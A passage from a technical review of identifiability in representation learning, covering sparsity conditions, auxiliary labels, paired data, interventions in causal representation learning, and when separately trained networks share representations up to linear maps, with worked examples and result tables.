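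Suppose that three observed variables depend on three factors as follows:

| Observed variable | Factors that affect it |
|---|---|
| x₁ | z₁, z₂ |
| x₂ | z₂, z₃ |
| x₃ | z₁, z₃ |

No variable depends on a single factor, so the condition of Moran and colleagues fails. The other condition holds, since x₁ and x₃ share only z₁, x₁ and x₂ share only z₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only z₃. The true Jacobian has six nonzero entries. If a rival model replaces z₁ and z₂ with two mixtures of them, x₂ and x₃ generally depend on both mixtures as well as on z₃, so its Jacobian has eight. A method that minimizes the number of nonzero entries will therefore reject the rival.

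The function must also be sufficiently nonlinear. If x₁ depended only on the sum z₁ + z₂, a rival solution could use this sum as a latent in place of z₁. Then x₁ would depend on one latent, x₂ on two and x₃ on three, again giving six dependencies in total. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring the relative effects of the factors on each variable to change from point to point.

The 2022 condition, called structural sparsity, can hold even when most dependencies are present. Suppose each of ten variables depends on all but one of ten factors, and each lacks a different factor. Then 90 of the 100 possible dependencies are present, but any nine of the variables have exactly one factor in common. The condition fails if two factors affect exactly the same variables. In a photograph of a room, for example, the lamp's brightness and the camera's direction may both affect every pixel, in which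 case no choice of pixels can separate them.

Zheng and colleagues tested a related penalty on three image datasets. It penalises the sum of the absolute values in the decoder's Jacobian, because the number of nonzero entries is hard to minimise directly. On Shapes3D, the penalty raised FactorVAE's average DCI disentanglement from 0.48 to 0.58 and that of EncDiff, a diffusion model, from 0.90 to 0.95. DisCo, which builds on a generative adversarial network, barely changed (0.710 to 0.712). On MPI3D, EncDiff's score fell slightly, from 0.68 to 0.67. Each average covers only three seeds, and many of the differences are smaller than the standard deviations.

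### Recovering sets of factors

Zheng and colleagues also ask what one can recover when the pattern of dependencies is not rich enough to isolate every factor. They take any two groups of observed variables and sort the factors into those that affect both groups, only the first, or only the second. According to their main theorem, the latents for each set contain no information from the other two, although factors within a set may still be mixed. Comparing many groups can divide the factors into smaller sets.

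The theorem assumes a smooth invertible function, sufficient nonlinearity and a density that is positive everywhere, which excludes factors with bounded ranges. It does not assume that the factors are independent. The learned model must have no more dependencies than the true one. Zheng and colleagues describe this requirement as a preference during training, not an assumption about the data, because the true process need not be sparse. They also prove that the pattern of dependencies is identifiable up to the order of the factors, so if the other assumptions hold, an analyst can check in a trained model which factors the pattern separates.

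One part of the main theorem seems to need a further condition. Suppose that

x₁ = z₁ + z₂² and x₂ = z₂

so that z₂ affects both variables and z₁ affects only the first. Define new latents ẑ₁ = z₁ + z₂ and ẑ₂ = z₂. The same data then satisfy

x₁ = ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ + ẑ₂² and x₂ = ẑ₂

Both models have three dependencies, and both meet the stated assumptions if the factors' density is positive everywhere. But ẑ₁ still mixes z₁ with the shared factor z₂, which the theorem is supposed to rule out. Requiring the factors to be independent in both models would exclude this rival model, because ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are correlated whenever z₁ and z₂ are independent. The example also affects two conditions that Zheng and colleagues add for recovering single factors, but not the 2022 condition.

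In their simulations, which used VAEs with three to five dimensions, factors from different sets were much less mixed than factors and latents overall, including in the direction that the example calls into question. A VAE's prior favours independent latents, which may have provided the missing condition.

The other parts of the theorem still hold, because mixing in those directions adds dependencies. Suppose that, in a photograph of a room, the floor's colour affects only the floor pixels, the wall's colour affects only the wall pixels, and the lamp's brightness and position affect both. If the remaining assumptions hold, the latents for the lamp depend only on its brightness and position, and the latent for the floor does not depend on the wall's colour. But the floor latent may encode how the floor looks under the lamp instead of its actual colour, and the two lamp latents may mix brightness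 and position in any smooth, invertible way.

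## Do labels, paired data or interventions reveal the causal factors?

Researchers can also collect more informative data and leave the generating function almost unrestricted. They may record a label with every image, find pairs of images that share some factors, or change a factor themselves before taking the picture. Each kind of data rules out wrong solutions that unlabelled images allow. But most of the theorems are about recovering statistically independent factors, and a cause is rarely independent of its effect.

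### Independent codes and causal codes

Suppose that a set of photographs shows a heater's dial and a thermometer in the same room. Let z₁ be the dial setting and z₂ the room temperature, both measured from their averages, with

z₂ = 2z₁ + w

where w is the effect of the weather. If z₁ and w are independent standard Gaussians, the dial and the temperature have a correlation of about 0.89. A causal code has one latent for each of them, so its latents are correlated too.

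A method that requires independent latents can't return this code. It may instead return z₁ and w, from which the decoder can compute the temperature, or z₂ and r = z₁ − 0.4z₂, the part of the dial setting that the temperature doesn't predict. Both codes have independent latents and reconstruct every photograph.

The two codes imply different effects when one latent changes and the other stays fixed. In the code with z₁ and w, raising the dial setting z₁ by one unit raises the temperature by two, as it does in the room. In the code with z₂ and r, raising the temperature z₂ by one unit turns the dial by 0.4, but warming the actual room does not turn the dial. The first code avoids this mistake but has no latent for temperature, so holding the room at a chosen temperature would require a different w for every dial setting.

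Causal representation learning tries to recover factors that influence one another, together with the graph of those influences. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes these influences with a structural equation model of the hidden factors. A variable is a causal factor in this model because of how the system responds when someone changes it, and it need not be independent of the others.

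### Labels that change the factors' distributions

The identifiable VAE (iVAE) uses an additional observed variable u, such as a class label, a time index or the place where someone took the picture. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, write the model as

p(x, z | u) = p(x | z) · p(z₁ | u) · … · p(z_d | u)

The observation is f(z) plus independent noise, and f is the same for every value of u. Only the distributions of the factors change. The function must be one-to-one, but there may be many more pixels than factors, so the theorem covers images. Given u, the factors are independent, and each has a density of the form

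p(zᵢ | u) ∝ Qᵢ(zᵢ) · exp( Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u) )

with k functions Tᵢⱼ per factor and weights λᵢⱼ that depend on u. A Gaussian factor with mean μ and variance σ² has k = 2. Its functions are z and z², and its weights are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²).

Data from a second setting can rule out a rotation that the first setting allows. For example, if two independent Gaussian factors both have variance 1 when u = A, rotating them by 45 degrees gives coordinates that are also independent. If the second factor has variance 4 when u = B, the same rotation gives coordinates with covariance −1.5. This rules out the rotation, because an alternative model must use the same decoder in both settings and keep its factors independent in each.

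To exclude every nonlinear alternative as well, the theorem requires dk + 1 values of u, including a baseline u₀, for which the dk differences in the weights, λ(u) − λ(u₀), are linearly independent vectors. For d Gaussian factors whose means and variances both change, this takes at least 2d + 1 settings, or five when d = 2. If only the variances change, k is 1 and the minimum is d + 1. But if the variances of all factors always rise and fall by the same proportion, no number of settings satisfies the condition.

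The proof compares two models that produce the same data in every setting:

1. Both models add noise with the same distribution, so if their noisy data match, their noise-free data match too.
2. The log-density of x in setting u is the sum of the terms Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u), plus terms that depend only on x and terms that depend only on u. The Jacobian of f appears only in the terms that depend on x.
3. Subtracting the equation for u₀ from the equation for another setting removes everything that depends only on x, including the Jacobian.
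4. The dk remaining equations are linear in the functions Tᵢⱼ. Solving them gives T(z) = A · T̂(ẑ) + c, where ẑ are the rival's factors, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector.

For two Gaussian factors, the rest of the argument is school algebra. Both z₁ and z₁² must be linear combinations of ẑ₁, ẑ₁², ẑ₂ and ẑ₂², plus constants. If the expression for z₁ contained a square, z₁² would contain a fourth power, which isn't on the list. So z₁ = aẑ₁ + bẑ₂ + constant. Squaring this produces the cross term 2ab·ẑ₁ẑ₂, which isn't on the list either, so a or b must be zero. Each true factor therefore matches one rival factor, apart from scale and shift.

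This last step needs the squares of the factors. If a label changes only the means of Gaussian factors, the theorem identifies the factors only up to z = Aẑ + c, and Khemakhem and colleagues prove that A may still mix them. Such a label reduces the nonlinear problem to a linear one, which linear ICA can solve if the factors are independent and non-Gaussian when pooled across all settings.

In simulations with five factors and 40 settings of 1,000 samples each, the iVAE's latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true factors, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover them. The simulated data were generated to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The guarantee for training also assumes unlimited data and an encoder flexible enough to output the exact distribution of the factors given x and u. Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that the theorem extends to discrete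 observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

For causal factors, the main limitation is that they must be independent given u. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that the iVAE's prior can't represent dependencies that remain once u is fixed. Some correlated factors still qualify. For example, the dial setting and the hours of daylight both vary with the month, but they may be independent within any one month. The dial setting and the temperature don't qualify, because the dial affects the temperature in every month. The theorem does apply to z₁ and w, which are independent in each month, if their distributions change enough from month to month. The label then makes the independent code unique, but that code doesn't include the temperature.

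### Order in time

A time series can provide similar information without labels. It adds the condition that each factor is independent of the other factors' past values.

Suppose that two independent standard Gaussian factors have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 with their own previous values. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives coordinates that are also independent at any single moment. But the covariance between one new coordinate now and the other a step earlier is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, which rules out the rotation. If both factors had a correlation of 0.9, this covariance would be zero and the rotation could not be ruled out.

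Sprekeler and colleagues (2014) probably gave the first identifiability proof for general nonlinear mixing. Their proof requires every factor to have a different autocorrelation function, a condition that Hyvärinen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many cases. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2017) proved a theorem that instead requires sufficiently strong dependence over time and sufficient non-Gaussianity. Another approach divides the series into segments, between which the variances of the factors change, and uses the segment number as u. Later work infers the segments with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state switches the distributions, so the analyst doesn't need to know them.

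These theorems also assume that the factors evolve separately. If the room's temperature depends on how the dial was set an hour earlier, the true factors violate the condition that the method enforces.

### Pairs that share some factors

Noticing that two images have something in common is often easier than labeling what they share. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) gives the example that collecting pictures of different people wearing the same glasses is easier than defining labels for styles of glasses.

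*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves that pairs of images can be enough to recover the factors, even if nobody knows which factors the two images share. In the paper's model, the first image's factors are drawn independently. The second image keeps a random subset S of them and has new values for the other k. Any other model that fits the data must also represent every pair as a change in exactly k of its own factors.

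The ball on the rectangular field shows why this helps. Suppose the ball moves either horizontally or vertically between two pictures. Each move changes only one Cartesian coordinate, but in the earlier worked example a horizontal move changed both rotated-Gaussian coordinates. The rotated-Gaussian code therefore has the right distribution for single pictures but not for pairs.

The theorem assumes independent, continuous factors with the same distribution, a smooth invertible f, and a known, fixed k. It also requires that, for every factor i, two independently drawn sets of shared factors have a positive chance of having only i in common. As stated, this condition can't hold when only one of four or more factors changes, because two sets that each omit one factor have at least two in common. Comparing more than two sets at a time would presumably close this gap. The gap matters because pairs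 with fewer changes gave better codes in the experiments.

The training method relaxes the requirement to know k. For each pair of images, it computes the KL divergence between the encoder's two output distributions for each latent. It treats a latent as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences, and replaces its two distributions with their average. The decoder then reconstructs both images from codes that have the same distributions for the shared latents.

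Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised ones. The models trained on pairs consistently reached higher disentanglement scores on five datasets, and they remained competitive with the best unsupervised models selected using labels. The reconstruction loss on pairs also helped identify which models to keep, whereas no unsupervised loss had done so reliably in the 2019 study. Lower loss was correlated with better accuracy when a classifier was tested on factor values missing from its training data.

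Information about which factor changed helped only if it was complete. Older methods that use such information did better than the new one when exactly one factor changed and the information identified it, but worse when several factors changed and the information covered only one.

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) drops the assumption of independent factors and proves a weaker result. It considers two views of the same scene, such as a photograph and a recoloured copy. Content means the factors that both views share, and style means those that may differ. The factors may influence one another. Under the paper's conditions, one can recover the content as a block, up to an invertible map that may mix the content factors in any way. The theorem therefore separates an object's shape from its colour but doesn't split shape into height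 and width.

In the heater example, most pairs favour the independent code. If someone turns the dial and the weather stays the same, both dial and temperature change, but w doesn't. If only the weather changes, one variable changes in either code. The causal code does better only when the dial turns and the temperature stays the same, perhaps because someone has unplugged the heater.

### Interventions on the factors

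Unplugging the heater is an intervention on the temperature, since it removes the dial's influence on it. Komanduri and colleagues distinguish several kinds of intervention, which the room can illustrate:

- A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant. An air conditioner holds the room at exactly 20 degrees.
- A perfect intervention removes the influence of a variable's causes but may leave it random. With the heater unplugged, the temperature depends only on the weather.
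- An imperfect intervention changes how the causes act without removing them. Someone opens a vent, and each unit on the dial now adds one degree instead of two.

Interventional data needn't come in pairs. A researcher can compare one collection of photographs of the room in its normal state with another taken with the heater unplugged. Suppose the temperature is then a standard Gaussian independent of the dial. In the code with latents for z₁ and w, the encoder still computes the second latent as z₂ − 2z₁. The two latents were independent in the normal photographs, but their correlation is −0.89 in the new ones. An intervention that only removes influences can't create this dependence, so the data exclude the code. They also exclude the code with latents for z₂ and r, because the intervention targeted one factor but changed the distributions of both latents.

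Intervening on the dial alone would not have distinguished the causal code from the independent one. If an experimenter sets the dial at random, the distribution of z₁ changes and that of w does not, which is consistent with both codes. Squires and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that, in linear models, if even one hidden factor lacks an intervention, different causal models can fit all the data equally well.

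They also prove that one intervention per factor is enough in the linear case. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) allow nonlinear mixing but keep linear causal relations with Gaussian noise. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) do not restrict the mixing or the causal relations to a particular functional form. All three papers also use data from the undisturbed system, and none requires the analyst to know in advance which factor an intervention targets.

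| Theorem | Mixing function | Relations among the factors | Perfect interventions that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One per factor |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Nonlinear | Linear, Gaussian noise | One per factor |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, two factors | Nonlinear | Nonlinear | One per factor, if the distributions are not finely tuned to each other |
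| Von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Nonlinear | Nonlinear | Two different ones per factor |

A system with ten hidden factors thus needs ten or twenty experiments, each of which must act on only one factor. The interventions also have to be perfect. If the vent only lowers the dial's effect on the temperature from 2 to 1, we can replace the temperature with the mixture z₂ + cz₁, for any number c. The dial's effect on this mixture falls from 2 + c to 1 + c, which also looks like an imperfect intervention on a single factor. The photographs are then not enough to tell the temperature from the mixture, unless c makes one of the effects zero.

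Much less is needed when the causal variables are observed and only the graph is unknown. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna, 2025) proves that two additional environments can be enough for any number of variables. The noise terms must be Gaussian, and their variances must differ sufficiently between environments while the causal mechanisms stay the same. The graph depends only on which entries of the Jacobian of f⁻¹ are zero, and under the theorem's conditions these can be found at a single point. Nonlinear ICA has to determine the whole function, and the number of environments it usually requires grows with the number of factors. Montagna's result would help someone who had a table of dial settings and temperatures, but not someone who has only photographs and must first find out which variables to put in the table.

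### Can an additive-noise model replace interventions?

Since interventions are expensive, some researchers try to replace them with assumptions about the causal relations. An additive-noise model writes each variable as a function of its causes plus independent noise, as in z₂ = h(z₁) + w. For two observed variables and a nonlinear h, this model usually determines the direction of causation, because one can't also write z₁ as a function of z₂ plus noise independent of z₂.

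Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, ask whether this also works for hidden factors behind nonlinear mixing. Their positive result assumes that a model has already found the right graph and has one latent per factor. The latent for any factor with a cause can then differ from that factor only in scale and shift. For example, an exponential scale for temperature would violate the additive noise assumption, because the same change in weather would have a larger effect in a warm room than in a cold one.

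Latents can still mix factors under this assumption. Ong and colleagues give a counterexample in which the encoder returns z₁ and z₂ − h(z₁). The second latent equals w, so the two are independent and satisfy an additive-noise model whose graph has no arrows. In the heater example, this is the code without a temperature latent. Any set of independent latents satisfies an additive-noise model without arrows, so all the rivals built from z₁ and w with the rotated-Gaussian map also remain possible. Even with linear mixing, Welch and colleagues (2024) found that such models identify the factors only up to layers of the causal order.

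Ong and colleagues argue that training may avoid these solutions in practice. Their autoencoder, LANCA, learns a graph and, for each latent, a function that predicts it from its supposed causes. It subtracts each prediction from the latent and penalises dependence among the remainders. The encoder is deterministic, because a VAE's sampling noise would become part of the remainders.

The results don't settle whether LANCA finds the causal structure. One test uses simulated pictures of a pendulum, in which the pendulum's angle and the position of a light determine the length and position of a shadow. The structural Hamming distance counts the arrows one must add, remove or reverse to obtain the true graph. LANCA averaged 4.0 over ten seeds, compared with 5.3 for an earlier unsupervised method and 7.4 for a version of that method trained with labels. But the true graph has four arrows, from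 each of the two causes to each of the two effects, so the graph with no arrows, which is the one in the counterexample, would also score 4. The average is therefore weak evidence, although LANCA's generated images did show some of the expected effects of changing a cause.

Ong and colleagues also used the true factors to choose every method's hyperparameters, which they call "oracle validation". This allows a fair comparison of what the methods can achieve, but someone with unlabelled pictures couldn't choose hyperparameters this way.

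### Where the necessary data exist

Tests on real data are much weaker than the simulations. The five datasets in the experiments with image pairs include MPI3D's photographs of a robot arm. But Locatello and colleagues formed the pairs by sampling from the known factors, so they controlled how many factors changed between the two images and ensured that the factors were independent. They left datasets with unknown factors to future work. In an ordinary video, the arm's position, the objects and the lighting may all change between two consecutive frames.

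Khemakhem and colleagues applied the iVAE to brain scans of the hippocampus to find the direction of influence between regions. The resulting graph had two anatomically impossible links, but both could be explained as indirect effects, unlike those found by an older method. Nobody knows the full true graph, so this tests only whether the result is plausible, and on one small problem. The variables are also measured directly by the scanner rather than hidden. Of the 2025 papers, Montagna's uses synthetic data, and Ong and colleagues' uses simulated and rendered images.

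A matching theorem doesn't guarantee good training either, as SlowVAE's drop in score on the altered Shapes3D images showed.

Researchers can obtain the necessary interventions more often in some fields than in others. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that randomised experiments are unfeasible or unethical in many situations, and that large public datasets rarely include targeted interventions. Genetics is among the more favourable fields, since biologists can switch off chosen genes in thousands of cells. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) treats each of these perturbations as an intervention on a small, unknown set of hidden factors. Even there, the experimenter targets a gene rather than a factor. If switching off that gene changes two hidden factors, the experiment does not meet the 2023 theorems' requirement that each intervention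 act on a single factor. The experimenter would already need some way to measure the factors to confirm that an intervention changed only one.

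## Does the impossibility result apply to representations inside trained networks?

Unlike the hidden factors behind a photograph, a trained network's weights and activations can all be read. A researcher can also set an activation to any value and run the network again to see how the output changes. This access removes some of the ambiguity, but how much depends on what the researcher wants to recover.

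### The world's factors and the network's variables

Suppose a network takes pictures of the ball on the rectangular field and predicts which of the four corner flags is nearest. The ball's horizontal and vertical positions are the two factors that produce the pictures, but the network might compute with something else, such as the ball's distances from the four flags. In that case, a researcher who reports the distances describes the computation correctly but doesn't recover the factors, while reporting the positions does the reverse. Researchers who make claims about a network's "features" often don't specify whether they mean the factors that produced the data or the quantities the network computes with.

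If the goal is to recover the factors that generated the data, the impossibility theorem applies much as before to a network trained only on unlabelled images, because measuring its activations exactly doesn't show whether they mix those factors. Networks trained to predict labels or the next word have more information, which can reduce the ambiguity, as labels do in the iVAE.

If the target is the network's own variables, there are no unknown values to infer. The open question is how to describe the known ones. Let h be the activations at some layer and g the function that the remaining layers compute from them. For any invertible map a, the new variables h′ = a(h) determine the same output, because

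g(a⁻¹(h′)) = g(h)

The algebra of the impossibility theorem is the same when the observations x are a network's activations instead of images. The theorem therefore applies in full to an autoencoder trained on the activations alone, unless something restricts the decoder.

However, the researcher also knows g, and can prefer descriptions that make g simple. For some layers, this narrows the choice of axes. A ReLU, for example, sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron, so it is more complicated to describe using rotated combinations of neurons. Simplicity doesn't narrow the choice if the next step only multiplies h by a weight matrix W, because Wh = (WA⁻¹)(Ah) for every invertible matrix A, so Ah is as good a description as h. The researcher can get further evidence by changing activations, but first has to decide which direction to change.

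### Models that make the same predictions

Language models and image classifiers usually compute probabilities from their last layer in the same way. Let f(x) be the final-layer representation of an input x, a vector of M numbers, and let w_y be a learned vector for each possible output y, such as a class or the next token (a word or part of a word). The dot product f(x)·w_y is the logit of y, and

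p(y | x) = exp( f(x)·w_y ) / Σ exp( f(x)·w_k )

where the sum runs over all possible outputs k. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that two such models with identical probabilities have the same final-layer representations up to a linear map. The argument is short:

1. In the ratio of two probabilities, the denominators cancel. For outputs A and B, log [ p(A | x) / p(B | x) ] = f(x)·(w_A − w_B).
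2. If a second model with representation f̂ and output vectors ŵ has the same probabilities, then f(x)·(w_A − w_B) = f̂(x)·(ŵ_A − ŵ_B).
3. Choose M such pairs of outputs, and let the differences be the columns of two matrices L and L̂. Then Lᵀ f(x) = L̂ᵀ f̂(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f̂(x) = (L̂ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x), and the matrix in front of f(x) is the same for every input.

The proof makes no assumption about hidden factors or about the layers that compute f. It requires M pairs of outputs with linearly independent differences, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, so there must be at least M + 1 outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens but only on the order of a thousand dimensions. A classifier with ten classes can't meet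 the condition if its last layer has more than nine dimensions.

The remaining linear map can still mix all the coordinates. Suppose two models each have three outputs, A, B and C, and a two-dimensional representation. In the first, w_A − w_C = (1, 0), w_B − w_C = (0, 1) and f(x) = (2, 1), so the log-ratios of A and B to C are 2 and 1, and the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. In the second, the differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and f̂(x) = (1.5, 0.5). The log-ratios and probabilities are the same, but each coordinate of f̂(x) is half the sum or half the difference of the coordinates of f(x).

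In experiments, Roeder and colleagues found that the representations of separately trained models came closer to matching up to a linear transformation with more data, larger networks and longer training. This is evidence of statistical but not structural identifiability.

### Which properties do equivalent models share?

A linear map can change lengths, angles and individual coordinates, but it keeps parallel lines parallel. This matters for language models, in which the vector from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) ask whether such a pattern follows from a model's predictions or is specific to one model. Under the diversity condition, the representations of models with the same predictions are related by an invertible linear map, so the pattern holds in all of these models or in none.

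Marconato and colleagues extend the analysis to models that violate the diversity condition or have different numbers of dimensions. In such models, part of f(x) may have no effect on any prediction. For example, if all differences between output vectors lie in one plane, the coordinate perpendicular to that plane could store anything, even the square of another coordinate, without changing any probability. They therefore project the representations onto the directions that affect the dot products, and prove that these projections agree up to an invertible linear map.

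Outside those directions, a parallelogram of word vectors in one model may be bent in another model that makes identical predictions. A pattern found in the complete activations may therefore be peculiar to one model, even if it is linear. Patterns that follow from the predictions are safer. For example, the paper considers texts followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" Suppose a flat boundary separates the texts for which "yes" is the most likely next token from those for which "no" is. The paper gives conditions under which every equivalent model has such a boundary.

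### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Two real training runs never produce exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the average KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their representations remain far from linearly related. They construct such models by rearranging the output vectors and moving the inputs along with them.

As an example with four labels and two dimensions, suppose that all inputs with the same label have the same representation, a vector of length 1, and that the label's output vector points in the same direction but has length ρ.

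| Label | Direction in the first model | Direction in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| C | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| D | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

No linear map turns the first arrangement into the second. A and C point in opposite directions in the first model, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in the second model they are at right angles. Yet with ρ = 10 both models give the correct label a probability of about 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them is only about 0.0005 nats, compared with 0.033 at ρ = 5. As ρ increases, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the representations stay the same.

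The two models differ only in the probabilities they assign to the wrong labels. With ρ = 10 and an input labelled A, the first model makes B about 22,000 times as likely as C, and the second does the reverse. The exact theorem uses the logarithms of these ratios, but the KL divergence weights them by probability, so they barely affect it. A corollary extends this to training, showing that if every input in a dataset has one label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have representations that are not linearly related.

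Nielsen and colleagues also found large differences between the representations of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, although the classifiers performed similarly well. The cause appeared to resemble the one in the proof. On synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. The paper also defines a different distance between models' predictions, and closeness under that distance guarantees similar representations. Ordinary training doesn't minimise it, so low loss in two runs isn't sufficient evidence that their representations match. The same problem probably affects language models, because long passages of text rarely recur and most have only one observed continuation.

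### Layers before the last

Interpretability researchers often study earlier layers, which affect the output through further nonlinear steps. Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate result for these. Suppose that two runs compute the same outputs, that the layers after the one of interest form a smooth and invertible function g, and that g nearly preserves distances. For nearby points z and z′, the last condition is

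‖z − z′‖ / (1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L) ‖z − z′‖

with a small constant L. If ĝ is the corresponding function in the second run, ĝ⁻¹(g(z)) converts the first run's representation into the second's. When L is zero and the representations fill a convex region, this conversion is a rigid transformation (a combination of rotation, reflection and shift), as in the argument for local isometries. When L is small, the two representations agree up to a rigid transformation with an error of at most

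ε = c · √(2L + L²) · Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between two representations and c depends only on the number of dimensions.

The guarantee is numerically weak. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so the bound is smaller than Δ only if L is below about 0.0014, which means the later layers must preserve distances to within about 0.14%. In higher dimensions c is larger. The theorem is a reason to expect agreement from networks that distort distances little, but it can't guarantee agreement for a network of realistic size. Invertibility is also a strong requirement, since the later layers of a classifier usually discard information.

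The application to language models seems to need a further condition. Nelson and colleagues treat the final layer as the output on which two runs agree, but by the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, the runs agree there only up to a linear map. If the remaining layers did nothing, L would be zero and the layer of interest would be the final one. One can stretch that layer's coordinates unevenly as long as the output vectors compensate. Without restricting the output vectors too, one can therefore expect agreement only up to a linear map.

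Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that L is hard to measure, but argue that common training techniques, such as weight decay and normalisation, push it towards small values. They tested its effect by training pairs of small autoencoders on images of handwritten digits. Pairs whose decoders had lower distortion learned representations that agreed more closely up to a rigid transformation, even though the reconstructions were imperfect. However, the networks with the least distortion were also nearly linear. Linear autoencoders approximate PCA, so close agreement between these networks is less surprising.

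### Can ICA choose the axes?

If a representation is determined only up to a rigid or linear map, each coordinate may still be a mixture of latent factors. Nelson and colleagues propose applying linear ICA to the activations after training. They first rescale and decorrelate the activations, as is standard, which leaves only a rotation for ICA to find. They prove in their second theorem that if two runs nearly agree up to a linear map, and ICA has a clear optimum in both, then the ICA coordinates nearly agree up to order and sign. The theorem does not require the network's variables to be truly independent. If they aren't, ICA can still return the same coordinates each time, but there is less reason to think those coordinates are meaningful.

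The test used pairs of separately trained models. The table gives the average remaining distance between matched representations as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations. Masked autoencoders are networks that learn to fill in hidden parts of an input.

| Pair of models | Reordering and sign changes only | Best rigid map with rescaling | Best linear map | ICA, then reordering |
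|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (language model) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The rigid and linear maps were fitted using both models' representations of the same inputs, whereas ICA ran on each model separately. ICA achieved 25% to 59% of the best rigid map's improvement. Nelson and colleagues describe the language models' linear agreement as excellent, but the error of 0.131 is about three to four times the errors of the masked autoencoders. All the figures come from the models' training data. For Pythia and ResNet-18, the comparison used the layer just before the output, so it doesn't test the theorem about earlier layers.

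A third theorem gives conditions under which applying ICA to the latents approximately recovers the true factors, up to order and sign. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the generating function must nearly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct perfectly with a decoder that also nearly preserves distances. The theorem extends the earlier result for local isometries to functions that are only close to being isometries. Like that result, it depends on assumptions about the world.

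Nelson and colleagues tested this by training ordinary autoencoders on four benchmarks, applying ICA to their latents, and comparing the results with published scores for specialised methods. The table shows modularity, the extent to which each latent encodes only one factor.

| Dataset | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA | β-VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
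| Falcor3D (rendered living room) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Isaac3D (rendered kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

ICA helped greatly on the three rendered datasets but hardly at all on the real photographs. It also spread each factor over more latents than the VAEs did, with an average compactness of 0.40, compared with 0.55 for β-VAE and 0.59 for β-TCVAE. As in the tests of LANCA, the hyperparameters for every method were chosen using the true factors.

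The most practical test used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. These images differ for technical reasons, such as coming from different plates, as well as biological ones. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers on 80% of the plates to tell cells with an altered gene from unaltered ones, and tested them on the other plates. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For the gene MTOR, the AUROC was 0.663 with the original activations, 0.690 after decorrelation, 0.679 after decorrelation and a random rotation, and 0.705 after ICA. ICA scored highest for all six genes, although for PLK1 it improved on decorrelation by only 0.004.

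These classifiers consisted of decision trees, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, so their accuracy depends on the choice of axes. The comparison with random rotation therefore suggests that the ICA axes separate useful information better than random ones. It doesn't show that the ICA axes correspond to true biological factors, which nobody has measured in these cells.

### When is a representation linear in the world's factors?

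The argument with logits compared two models. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, in effect replace one of them with the process that generated the labels. They assume that the true log-ratio of any two labels is linear in the factors z:

log [ p(A | z) / p(B | z) ] = (w*_A − w*_B)·z

Let n′ be the number of independent combinations of factors on which these log-ratios depend. If the network's representation has at least n′ dimensions and training reaches the lowest possible loss, the network matches the true probabilities. The same algebra as before then gives

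f(x) = Az + ν(z)

where A is a fixed matrix, and ν(z) is a part that has no effect on the predictions and may be any function of the factors.

The network that names the nearest corner flag provides an example. Suppose the people who labelled the pictures made mistakes, and chose each flag with a probability proportional to exp(−k · d²), where d is its distance from the ball and k is a constant. If p is the ball's position measured from the centre, and c_A and c_B are the positions of two flags, the log-ratio is

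k · ( ‖p − c_B‖² − ‖p − c_A‖² ) = 2k · (c_A − c_B)·p

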